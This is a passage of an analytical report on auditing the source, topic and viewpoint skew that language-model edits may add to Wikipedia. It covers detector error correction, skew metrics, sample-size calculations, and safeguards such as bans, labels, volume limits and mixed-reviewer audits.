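| Wrote a section's opening paragraph | 87% | 54–63% |
| Continued a human paragraph | 85% | 51–55% |
| Summarised an article | 91% | 58–65% |
| Made a paragraph more neutral | 80% | 56–62% |
| Made a sentence more neutral | 64% | 52–57% |

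The last row matters most for viewpoint skew. A model that rewrites a sentence for neutrality can change the sentence's slant, and detectors are worst at finding this kind of edit.

A detector trained on generated articles relied heavily on superficial cues such as heading marks, and it never scored above about 73% on the editing tasks. The same detector trained on editing tasks instead averaged about 90% across those tasks and generated articles, news and reviews. The benchmark doesn't cover translation or the commercial detector Pangram, and its models are now old.

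### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Running a second detector is of limited help because it can miss many of the same articles as the first. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 105 articles from sites known for machine-written content. If a model wrote all of them, each detector missed about 30%. The published counts imply that both missed 23 of the same articles, compared with about 10 if their misses had been unrelated.

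The choice of detector also affects the total. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and 500 that it had labelled as human-written. GPTZero gave the same label to 88.2% of them. It labelled 108 of the articles in the AI group as human-written, but only 10 in the human group as AI-written.

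An auditor who knows how often a detector errs can correct the total. If *f* is the share of texts that the detector flags, *e* the share of human texts it flags by mistake, and *d* the share of model texts it catches, the model's true share is

(*f* − *e*) / (*d* − *e*)

Suppose a detector flags 122 of 1,000 new articles. It also flags 2% of articles written before ChatGPT, and those flags must be mistakes. In a test set, it catches 70% of the model-written text. The estimated share of new articles written by a model is then (0.122 − 0.02)/(0.70 − 0.02), or 15%, which is about 150 articles. By this estimate, the detector found 105 of them, missed 45, and wrongly flagged 17 human-written ones.

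In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million web pages. They used pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms, and let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site. One detector they tested, Binoculars, caught only 15% of the model text in languages other than English. They warn that detectors are weakest on short texts. If articles grow longer, a detector will find more of the model's text even if the model's share hasn't changed.

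A new version of the detector can have the same effect. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), the May 2026 version of Pangram finds more AI text in long documents and wrongly flags less writing by non-native English speakers. An audit covering several years should therefore use the same version on all the text.

An audit can tolerate some mislabelled articles if it allows for them, but these corrections apply to totals and can't show who wrote a given article. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, a Taiwanese news report on the volunteers who clean up AI text, explains that even a very high detector score doesn't justify speedy deletion on English Wikipedia by itself. The volunteers also check the edit history and whether each source supports its claim. In an article on a beetle, they found German and French sources that were real but off topic, including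 one about a different creature.

### How much of Wikipedia models have written

Published estimates range from 1% to 20%, partly because they measure different things.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) ran GPTZero and Binoculars on recently created pages, with cut-offs strict enough to give only 1% false alarms. It estimated that models had written about 5% of new English articles, as a lower bound. Pangram's later figures were about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15–16% in early 2026. Reviewers turn many drafts down, so these figures reflect what people submit more than what readers see. Pangram's figure may have fallen in 2026 because people used models less or because they disguised the text better.

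Wiki Education ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on the 3,078 new articles that its students and other participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. These contributors had training and supervision, and some of them wrote before ChatGPT existed, so the figure is weak evidence about other newcomers.

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, putting the impact of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article. This figure measures the effect on existing articles in those categories, where much of the text is older than chatbots, rather than the share of new articles written by models. Both kinds of estimate can be right. If an encyclopedia of a million articles gains 50,000 in a year and a model writes 5% of those, the model has written 2,500 articles,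 or about 0.2% of the whole.

An auditor should look at new text to find out how a model is affecting a project now, because new text can be strongly skewed long before the skew is visible in the project as a whole. The auditor also needs the model's share of all text, preferably weighted by how often people read each part, to find out what readers see.

### Building a comparison group

Nobody has a perfectly neutral encyclopedia to compare Wikipedia with. In their October 2025 recommendations for research on neutrality, Johnson and colleagues say they "cannot overemphasize" the importance of choosing the baseline carefully and being open about its shortcomings.

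The natural baseline for a model's writing is similar text by people. The auditor pairs each model-written article with a human one of the same type, on the same kind of subject and from the same month, such as two new biographies of footballers. Song and colleagues matched WikiVault's articles similarly. The date matters because outlets close, put up paywalls or lose editors' trust. English Wikipedia, for example, treats the technology site CNET as generally reliable only before October 2020.

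An audit of topic skew is the exception, because matching on topic would force the two groups to cover the same subjects and hide the difference the auditor is looking for. In this audit, the groups should match only on date, article type and the editors' experience.

Editors who use a model may also have had different habits from other editors before they started. An audit can address this by comparing the same people's edits before and after they began using the model. A better method is a trial that gives a suggestion tool to a random half of the editors who want it.

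Matching may select articles that aren't typical. Johnson and colleagues give the example of current members of Congress, whose articles come under stricter rules for living people and get extra scrutiny. A model's bias might be much more likely to survive in articles on obscure villages.

They also advise separating bias in the available sources from bias in how editors choose among them. If Reuters published 60% of the reliable reports on a flood, an editor who cites Reuters 60% of the time shows no preference for it. Where possible, an auditor should therefore list the sources that could have supported each claim and count how often the model and the editors picked each outlet when it was on the list.

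### A measure for each kind of skew

**For source skew**, the simplest measure is the share of citations that goes to the favoured outlets, such as the three in the thousand-citations example. This works when the auditor already suspects particular outlets. Otherwise, entropy summarises how evenly the citations are spread. If *p* is each outlet's share, entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

When four outlets each receive 25% of the citations, the entropy *H* is 2. When one receives 70% and the others 10% each, *H* is 1.36. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally cited outlets that would have the same entropy, which is 4 in the first case and about 2.6 in the second.

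Entropy doesn't show which outlets are cited most. If the model starts favouring a different newspaper to the same degree, *H* stays the same, so an auditor should report each outlet's share as well. Entropy also falls when editors stop citing unreliable sites, which is an improvement. The auditor can avoid mistaking this for a skew by counting only outlets that editors already consider reliable. Because small samples miss rare outlets, the auditor should compare samples with equal numbers of citations.

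Neither measure needs anyone to rate the outlets' politics, which is a considerable advantage. Johnson and colleagues describe a study of 29 million Wikipedia citations that could match only 16.6% to a political rating and 10.4% to a reliability rating. About 15% had no web address, so an auditor who counts only links would miss them. That matters because models may avoid offline sources. In Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), the art historian Oliver Wunsch says chatbots prefer free online sources to authoritative books and paywalled scholarship.

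**For topic skew**, the auditor sorts each group's articles into subjects and measures the distance between the two distributions. One simple distance is half the sum of the differences in share:

| Subject | Human articles | Model articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Places | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Science | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Arts | 10% | 5% | 5 |

The differences add up to 20, so the distance is 10 points, which means 10 of every 100 model articles would have to change subject for the two distributions to match.

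Two random samples from the same encyclopedia will also differ a little. To find out how much, the auditor can pool the articles, then shuffle the labels "human" and "model" and recalculate the distance a thousand times. If only a few shuffles produce 10 points or more, the difference is probably real. The result also depends on the categories. A model that writes about chemists and neglects botanists shows no skew if both count as "science".

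One way to measure **viewpoint skew** is with a slant score like Greenstein and Zhu's, which counts phrases typical of each party. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but Johnson and colleagues note that such scores suit only specific topics and often cover few articles. They are even more wary of software that scores text as positive or negative, because it can't distinguish a neutral sentence about someone's death from a hostile sentence about something harmless.

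Blind ratings by people with different views take more work but are closer to what the neutrality rule requires. For example, five left-leaning and five right-leaning people could rate pairs of articles without knowing who wrote them, on a scale from −2 (unfair to the left) to 2 (unfair to the right).

| Average rating | Human articles | Model articles |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | −0.3 | 0.2 |
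| Right-leaning raters | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Both groups | 0 | 0.5 |

Raters on the two sides disagree about where the middle is, but both groups put the model's articles half a point further left than the human-written ones. That is much stronger evidence than a complaint from one side. Each side should count equally in the average, however many raters it has. Raters may recognise a model's style, so the auditor should also ask them to guess who wrote each article and check whether the result holds among those who guessed wrong.

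Raters need to see the sources too, because from the text alone they can judge tone but not whether each view gets its due weight. Johnson and colleagues observe that most quantitative research covers only tone, which is easier to measure. They add that due weight applies to whole topic areas as well as to single articles, so a panel that reads articles one by one can miss an imbalance.

Their general advice is to use several measures and report all of them. The auditor should still name the main one before looking at the data. Someone who tests twenty outlets separately at the usual 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the model is unbiased.

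### How many edits to examine

The number depends mostly on the size of the lean. Suppose people pick source A over source B in 50% of cases and the model picks it in 55%. The auditor wants at most a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of edits needed in each group is

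*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.8416√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.8416 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.55, *p*₂ = 0.50 and *p̄* = 0.525, the first term in the brackets is 1.384 and the second is 0.594. The square of their sum is 3.912, and dividing that by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 1,565 edits per group.

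This is far more than the 400 suggestions the lone reviewer needed in the earlier example. That reviewer compared the model with a known rate of 50% and would have detected the lean only about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% roughly doubles the number of suggestions needed, and having to estimate the human rate as well doubles it again.

The formula assumes that the edits are independent, but edits to the same article tend to share subjects, sources and authors. If the auditor takes *k* edits from each article and the correlation between edits in the same article is *r*, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

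1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

With ten edits per article and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the auditor needs about 2,970 edits per group, from nearly 300 articles. Taking one edit from each of 1,565 articles would work equally well. Adding articles is usually better than taking more edits from each one.

| Rates to tell apart | Independent edits per group | Ten edits per article, correlation 0.1 |
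|---|---|---|
| 70% and 20% (the thousand citations) | 15 | 28 |
| 7.7% and 1.6% (Reuters in Li and Bakker's notes) | 186 | 354 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,565 | 2,973 |
| 52.5% and 50% | 6,275 | 11,921 |

The first row is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes large samples. Still, in an afternoon an auditor could find a lean as strong as the one in the thousand-citations example. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the work, so studying very small leans is practical only with measures that software can compute.

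Detector errors further increase the number of edits the auditor needs. In the example with 1,000 articles, 105 of the 122 flagged articles (86%) and 45 of the 878 others (5%) came from the model. Comparing flagged with unflagged articles therefore shows only 81% of the true difference, so a gap of 5 points looks like one of about 4. The auditor needs about 50% more edits to detect it.

### What can go wrong

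A language model used to rate the text may have the same bias as the model that wrote it, even if different companies made the two models. Johnson and colleagues also urge caution because Wikipedia is in the training data of most commercial models. A model may accept Wikipedia's usual framing because it learned from it. Model ratings can still be useful for large samples if people with different views rate part of the sample and their ratings show the same difference between the groups.

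Detectors can also make a skew appear where none exists, because they wrongly flag some people more than others. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that, in texts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram's scores tended to be higher for texts with more long words (a correlation of 0.34) and more academic vocabulary (0.35). This may be partly because models favour such words, but people who write formally may also be wrongly flagged more often. If a detector often mistakes non-native speakers' writing for a model's, and these editors write mostly about their own countries using local newspapers, the "model" group will seem to prefer those countries and newspapers. An auditor can check for this by running the detector on articles that the same kinds of editors wrote before ChatGPT. Wiki Education did something similar with its participants' older work, and Pangram flagged nothing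 from before late 2022.

Even when a detector correctly flags AI text, the editor may not have added it. Some flags on students' work came from AI text already in the articles they were editing. Running the detector only on the words each edit added is safer, although these passages are shorter and so harder to classify.

A difference in topics can look like a difference in slant or sources. Suppose that people and the model both cite outlet A in 40% of their citations about immigration and 10% of those about football. If immigration supplies half of the model's citations and a fifth of people's, and football supplies the rest, the model cites outlet A 25% of the time and people 16%. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the choice of subjects. An auditor can remove it by comparing citations within each subject or by reweighting both groups to the same mix of subjects. When Visokay and colleagues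 reweighted web pages this way, the gap in AI text between .com and .gov sites shrank from 23.6 points to 18.9, so the mix of pages accounted for about a fifth of the apparent difference.

Comparing the model's edits with human edits understates the skew if human editors start to copy the model. They may pick up the sources it cites most from articles they read, or a chatbot may have influenced what they think is worth mentioning. Suppose human editors used to cite three outlets 20% of the time, the model cites them 35% of the time, and human editors now do so 26% of the time. Comparing current texts shows a gap of 9 points, but the model is 15 points above the old baseline and has also shifted the human rate by up to 6 points. Articles from before late 2022 provide a baseline without this influence, but the news and the rules have changed since then. It is best to report both comparisons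 and the trend in human edits over time.

Researchers who don't know Wikipedia well can misjudge its edits. Johnson and colleagues point out that an editor who deletes criticism of a politician may be moving it to a separate article, and that a bad edit that lasted a few seconds matters much less than one that readers saw for months. They recommend reading examples as well as counting, following trends instead of relying on one snapshot, and publishing the data and code. They also advise researchers to show editors the exact passages they object to, because a general complaint about a long article is hard to act on.

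### What a null result means

An audit that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. In a pilot that offered machine-written article descriptions in Wikipedia's Android app, editors published 2,125 of them. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026) reports that editors later reverted only 20, too few for a statistically meaningful comparison with human descriptions. An audit with 300 edits per group would miss a difference between 55% and 50% more than three times in four.

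A confidence interval is more informative than the word "insignificant". If each group has 1,565 independent edits and a rate of 50%, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.5 to 3.5 points. This is good evidence against a lean of 10 points but is compatible with one of 3 points, which would mean 30,000 extra citations in every million. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand how large a lean would matter, and conclude that the model is acceptable only if the whole interval lies below that size.

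Even a precise null result covers only what the auditor measured. Equal shares of Reuters citations, for example, don't show which subjects the model neglects. A null result also doesn't show that the project is balanced, because the model and the editors may lean equally far in the same direction.

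## Choosing safeguards: bans, limits, labels, several models and mixed reviewers

The bias that a model adds to a project is roughly its share of contributions, times its own bias, times the fraction that survives review. A safeguard has to lower one of these numbers or make them easier to measure. A ban, the bluntest option, aims to bring the model's share close to zero.

### What English and German Wikipedia prohibit

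English Wikipedia introduced its ban in two steps. On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a guideline that only told people not to use large language models to generate new articles "from scratch" (quoted in Willison 2025). On 20 March 2026, they accepted a much broader rule, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited". Editors approved the rule by 40 votes to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*.

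The rule has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to copyedit their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other language editions if they know the other language well enough to check the translation and they also check the original's sources, as heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains. The copyediting exception originally covered "refinements", but editors had narrowed this to "basic copyedits" by 27 March, when Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quoted the rule.

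German Wikipedia had voted a month earlier, by 208 to 108, for a ban that also covers discussion pages. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, repeat offenders risk a permanent block. Editors may still use AI to correct spelling and grammar, translate if they check the whole text, and do research if they evaluate the material themselves. Some opponents argued that such a far-reaching decision should require a two-thirds majority. The proposal received 65.8%, just short of that.

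### Why editors wanted a ban

Editors argued mainly about accuracy, sourcing and workload. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026), a press review in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, cites coverage that attributed the rule to AI text often violating the ban on original research and the requirement that readers can verify claims. It also quotes the editor who proposed the rule, who said "holdouts of cautious optimism" were "turning to genuine worry". 404 Media quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" by reports about AI.

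Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, quotes the proposer's warning that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and do far more damage than a person. The warning concerns large numbers of bad edits, but edits that are individually fine can also add up to an overall skew.

Some editors value human writing for its own sake. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it is "important to Wikipedians that our content be written by humans". International Business Times UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". In the German debate, supporters wanted Wikipedia to stand out from "AI garbage on the internet".

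Wikipedia's information page on large language models does list "algorithmic bias" among the "systemic risks", and it warns that a model's text can be "neutral-seeming in tone, but not necessarily in substance". Alex Lum, an Australian administrator, told Information Age that large-scale use carries risks of bias, defamation and falsehood, and could create "a feedback loop of AI making something up". Both treat bias mainly as a fault in a particular text, and neither argues that many individually acceptable edits could add up to a skew. The ban may still reduce this kind of skew, but its adoption isn't evidence that editors had found any.

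### The thousand citations would break no rule

The English, German and Ukrainian Wikipedias would all allow the example of the thousand citations, in which editors wrote their own sentences and asked the model only for sources. English Wikipedia's ban "does not cover indirect use", according to its information page on large language models, so editors may ask a model for article ideas, an outline or a critique of existing text. The German rule permits research. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026 but lets editors use AI to find reliable sources, as InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports.

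Wikipedia's page on responsibly using large language models warns that a model may not recommend the best sources, which can "introduce bias into an article". It advises editors to read the sources themselves and write their own text. This protects against inaccurate summaries, but it doesn't stop the model from recommending the same good source to every editor.

The exceptions leave room for other kinds of skew:

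- **Translation** can import the source edition's choice of facts, sources and emphasis, as it did on Korean Wikipedia.
- **Copyediting** can change a text's meaning, though English Wikipedia limits this risk by confining it to spelling, punctuation, formatting and minor changes such as splitting a long sentence.
- **Article ideas** can produce a topic skew even if people write every word.

### What a ban costs

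Some people will use models despite a ban, and the ban gives them a reason to hide it. English Wikipedia asks editors to mention any AI use in the edit summary, the short note attached to each change. But its information page tells reviewers they needn't identify a specific fault before acting on text that almost certainly came from a model. Anyone who wants to keep the text has to show that it complies with the rules. This saves reviewers a lot of work, but an editor who admits to prohibited use gives others grounds to delete the text.

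Hidden use also makes an audit harder. In the previous section's example, models wrote 15% of new articles, and a detector caught 70% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the articles people wrote. Suppose a ban reduces the models' share to 5%. Out of 1,000 articles, the detector would flag 35 from models and 19 from people. People would have written more than a third of the flagged articles, compared with about a seventh before the ban. An auditor who compares flagged with unflagged articles would measure only 63% of the true difference between model and human writing, and so would need about two and a half times as many edits as with accurate labels.

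If a ban works, the same arithmetic means that a larger share of accusations will be false. To guard against this, English Wikipedia requires more evidence than writing style before sanctions, and German Wikipedia's rule is not to block anyone in doubtful cases. Even so, in the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused and having formal complaints dismissed. This is one side of one dispute, but it is the kind of mistake to expect. A German voter objected more broadly that "without detection methods and procedures, it's not enforceable."

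Small editions have more to lose from a ban because they have fewer people to write articles. The University of Edinburgh reports that MinT, Wikimedia's machine translation service, supports more than 70 languages that other services don't, including 27 that have no Wikipedia yet. An edition in one of these languages might get few articles without it. But the English, German and Ukrainian bans all exempt translation, so this is mainly an argument against a stricter ban. The smallest editions may have too few people to benefit from machine translation, as Zhu and Walker found with Google Translate.

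It is hard to tell whether the English ban has reduced the use of models. Pangram's estimates for early 2026 cover a period before or around the ban's adoption, so they don't measure its effect. In October, International Business Times UK reported that some AI text was still getting through. The veteran editor David Lovett told Adair that the rule isn't strict enough.

### Other safeguards compared

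The alternatives to a ban allow some use of models and try to control its effects.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Main cost or weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on generated text | The model's share of the text | Hidden use; model-suggested sources still allowed | Effect on skew unknown |
| Limit on volume | The model's share, and reviewers' workload | Fewer articles | Korean limit; effect unknown |
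| Labels | Whether people can count the model's edits together | Editors may not disclose use | Tags revealed WikiVault's volume |
| Flagging only | How much the model writes | Uneven scrutiny | Editors' use of AI against vandalism |
| Several models | Whether edits share one lean | Models often lean the same way | Strongly correlated errors |
| Assigned topics | Who chooses the subjects | Someone has to define the gaps | SuggestBot experiment |
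| Mixed reviewers | How much of the lean survives review | Needs many volunteers | Community Notes |
| Audits with a threshold | Whether anyone checks the whole project | Large samples; control over the tool | Mostly statistical reasoning |

### Limits on volume

A per-user limit, like Korean Wikipedia's daily cap, slows the heaviest users but doesn't limit the total. Fifty people publishing two machine translations a day produce 100 a day. If 150 more people do the same, the total rises to 400 without anyone breaking the limit.

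A limit on the model's share of all new text would be more direct, and the project can use the formula to set it. The earlier model has a lean of 0.10 towards source A, and 80% of that lean remains after review. If the project can tolerate an added lean of 0.005, the model's share must not exceed 0.005/(0.10 × 0.8), or 6.25%. The project should measure the share by amount of text, because WikiVault would have looked negligible in a count of edits.

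A limit may help mainly by giving reviewers time to read what the model produces. But extra time does little to reduce a bias that reviewers can't see in a single edit.

### Labels

A label lets people find a model's edits and count them together, though it doesn't reduce the model's bias. Wikipedia's failed proposal for a large language model policy would have required editors to check a model's output and disclose which model they used. An auditor needs that name to compare models. The version and task matter too, because a new version may have a different bias, and translating text carries different risks from suggesting a source.

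An automatic provenance tag is more reliable than asking people to remember to disclose AI use, but only a project's own tools can add one. When people paste text from an ordinary chatbot, the project depends on their honesty. At a Wiki Education panel in September 2026, Max Spero warned that without proper disclosure "we could enter this culture of much greater distrust". Spero has a commercial interest because his company sells the detector Pangram, but honest disclosure would reduce the need for detectors.

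Labels can also warn people, though this probably helps less than making the edits countable. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warnings didn't stop people's attitudes from shifting. *Writing for machine-assisted experiences*, Wikimedia's design guide for its software teams, asks for a disclaimer on generated content that explains how it can be wrong. For recommendations, it treats labels as optional but asks for a disclaimer in the instructions to editors. A disclaimer that suggestions can be wrong is useful when a source is bad, but it won't alert anyone to a good source that the tool recommends too often. A tool that suggests sources should therefore tag the resulting edits, even if readers never see a label.

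### Flagging problems instead of writing

A model that only points out problems leaves the writing to people, which is close to the Wikimedia Foundation's position. In its AI strategy of April 2025, the Foundation promised not to "replace Wikipedia's human-curated knowledge with AI". In its strategy for 2025–2028, under the motto "Humans First", it describes a role for AI in research, quality checks, error detection and countering vandalism. The design guide distinguishes tools that flag, recommend and generate, and says disclosure should be fullest when the output is hard to predict and mistakes could do serious harm.

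Jimmy Wales has moved between these categories. In August 2025 he proposed using ChatGPT to give newcomers advice on their rejected drafts, and tested it on one draft. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025), ChatGPT misidentified policies, suggested sources that didn't exist and recommended press releases, which the policies don't allow. Editors rejected the proposal. In June 2026 Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly "because you can't really trust it enough" (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). But he thought AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

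Wales's second idea carries less risk of errors, because an editor can check the news before adding it. It could still skew coverage, because the agent would select which news editors see. In an invented example, a project's articles on footballers contain 1,000 unsourced claims in total, and so do its articles on nurses. A model flags 600 of the claims about footballers and 300 of those about nurses, and editors fix every flagged claim. Although the model has written nothing and every flag was correct, 400 unsourced claims remain about footballers and 700 about nurses. The project can detect this imbalance by having people check a random sample of articles and comparing the problems they find with the model's flags.

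Other supporters of supervised use would let models do more. Yasseri thinks models could carry knowledge between language editions and bring their editors closer together, if people use them openly and supervise them. Many editors don't object to AI itself, and Lum told Information Age that they often use AI-based tools to detect vandalism. Supervision works well for that task because an editor can usually recognise vandalism, but not bias, from a single edit.

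### Why several models may add little

Using several models reduces skew only if their leans differ. By the variance formula, *k* models whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *k* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found in forecasting, even a hundred models are worth only 1.3 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, typical of human forecasters, they would be worth almost five. Editing tasks may have different correlations, but models also tended to agree when they ranked news outlets and reworded opinions.

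Mixing models can even be worse than using only the one that leans least. If three models have leans of 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 towards the same outlet, dividing the work equally gives an average lean of 0.10, while using only the third gives 0.08. If the third model had a lean of −0.07 instead, the mixture would average 0.05, less than any of the three alone. The project therefore has to measure the leans before it knows whether mixing will help.

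In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper for Wikimedia's Swiss association, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) want the Wikimedia movement to support publicly developed AI models. That would make the movement less dependent on a few companies, but a public model trained on much the same web text as those companies' models could still share their biases.

Using several models does help with auditing. If a tool picks a model at random for each request and tags the result with the model's name, differences between the models' edits can't come from differences between editors. The project could then drop a model whose edits stand out. It would still need human edits for comparison to find a bias that all the models share.

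### Taking the choice of topic away from the model

A project can prevent a model's preferences from deciding which subjects are covered by giving the model a list of subjects. If the tool picks from the list at random, it adds no preference of its own, but it reproduces any skew in the list. For instance, a random selection of English Wikipedia's biographies for translation would mostly be about men.

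Giving priority to neglected subjects can narrow the gap. In the SuggestBot experiment, editors readily accepted recommendations on such subjects, but those recommendations also matched their interests. Volunteers can walk away from subjects that bore them, so purely random assignments might be less popular.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a gap. Editors could disagree over whether their encyclopedia needs more articles about villages or about women scientists, but a public list would let them debate those priorities instead of inheriting a model's unexplained choices. Some gaps will be hard to fill even once they are listed. Tarkowski and Valdelli note that Wikipedia's requirement for verifiable sources has favoured the Global North from the start, because the early web made sources from there easier to cite.

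### Reviewers who usually disagree

A project could require approval from people who usually disagree before it publishes a model's text, as X does for Community Notes with its bridging algorithm. This is the best available protection against a political lean, but it requires many reviewers. With ten ratings per article, a thousand articles would need 10,000 ratings, and people take much longer to judge an article than a short note. Mixed reviewers also miss leans that neither side minds, such as the AI notes' preference for Reuters.

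An encyclopedia could reduce the work for such a panel by having it review only a tool's instructions and a random sample of its output. The study of Grok's comments on abortion posts suggests that this review would be worthwhile, because rejecting a single guideline would have prevented most of the political difference. But the panel would not have access to the instructions that editors write for their own chatbots.

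### Audits that can pause a tool

An audit reduces skew only if the project acts on what it finds. A project can decide in advance what to measure, what threshold will trigger action and what that action will be. For instance, it could agree to pause a tool if the share of the tool's citations that go to any major outlet exceeds the share among human editors' citations by more than five percentage points. Agreeing on the threshold beforehand makes it harder for the tool's supporters to explain away a bad result, or for its opponents to exaggerate a small difference.

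Repeated audits produce false alarms. If an unbiased tool has a 5% risk of failing each monthly audit by chance, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year. Pausing the tool only after two consecutive failures reduces the yearly risk of a mistaken pause to under 3%, if each audit uses a new sample. However, this rule also delays the response to real bias. If each audit has an 80% chance of detecting the bias, the chance of a pause within the first two months is 64%.

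A pause requires control over the tool. The Wikimedia Foundation could stop its trial of AI summaries within two days, but nobody at Wikipedia can pause ChatGPT. Editors have also been reluctant to set up permanent checks on large batches of articles. In 2022, English Wikipedia considered a noticeboard for discussing mass article creation and the sources behind it. Editors could have used it to review many articles together, but the proposal failed (RoySmith, Katie and TheSandDoctor, 2022, *Arbitration Committee/Requests for comment/Article creation at scale/Closing statement*).

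### A large edition with many reviewers

Suppose people write 20,000 new articles a month on a large edition, and models would write another 2,000 if the rules allowed labelled drafts. Under a ban, people would still publish 500 model-written articles without disclosing it. The model again has a lean of 0.10 towards source A, and 80% of that lean survives review.

With labelled drafts, the model's share of new articles is 9.1%, which adds a lean of 0.007, or about four extra citations of A in every thousand choices between A and B. With the ban, the share is 2.4%, which adds about one extra citation per thousand choices. Skew alone is therefore a weak reason for this edition to ban drafts. False claims and the work of checking 2,000 drafts are better reasons, and the edition would lose only a small part of its growth without those drafts.

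The edition's editors should worry more about the sources that models suggest, which the ban does not address. If editors take a fifth of their citations from a chatbot with the same lean, and 80% of that lean survives, there will be eight extra citations of A per thousand, twice as many as from the labelled drafts.

A sensible policy would therefore keep the ban but offer editors a source finder that is more convenient than a chatbot. It would search only outlets editors already consider reliable, choose at random between equally good reports, and tag each citation it supplies. A politically mixed panel would approve its instructions. Every month, software would compare 1,565 tagged citations with as many untagged ones, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 50%. Two consecutive failures would pause the tool. The auditors should also report results by subject,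 because a small average lean can hide a strong one in a particular subject, such as villages.

### A small edition with few reviewers

On a small edition, people write 100 articles a month. A translation tool could add 500, but reviewers have time to check only 200. Suppose the translations have a lean of 0.10 towards source A, mostly inherited from English Wikipedia, and a careful review removes half of that lean.

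| Policy | New articles a month | Translated share | Extra citations of A per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on translation | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Limit of 200 translations | 300 | 67% | 17 |
| No limit | 600 | 83% | 33 |

The limit halves the skew while tripling the number of new articles. The skew falls mainly because somebody reviews every translation; the translated share drops only from 83% to 67%. If reviewers removed none of the skew, the limit would lower it only from 42 to 33.

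The limit is a good choice for this edition if the reviewers know what to look for. They can add a local source wherever a suitable one exists, even if the English one is accurate. Editors should choose the subjects from their own list of gaps and translate from more than one language edition. The tool should tag every translation automatically, because the edition has nobody to spare to find them later.

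The smaller edition's audits have to be smaller too. If it takes one citation from each human-written article, it would need almost 16 months to collect the 1,565 that the larger edition checks every month. It could collect 170 in less than two months, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 50%. It should also pause the tool after one failed audit instead of two, because a second audit would take almost two more months and the tool could add nearly 400 articles in that time. A mistaken pause would only delay translations that editors can publish later.
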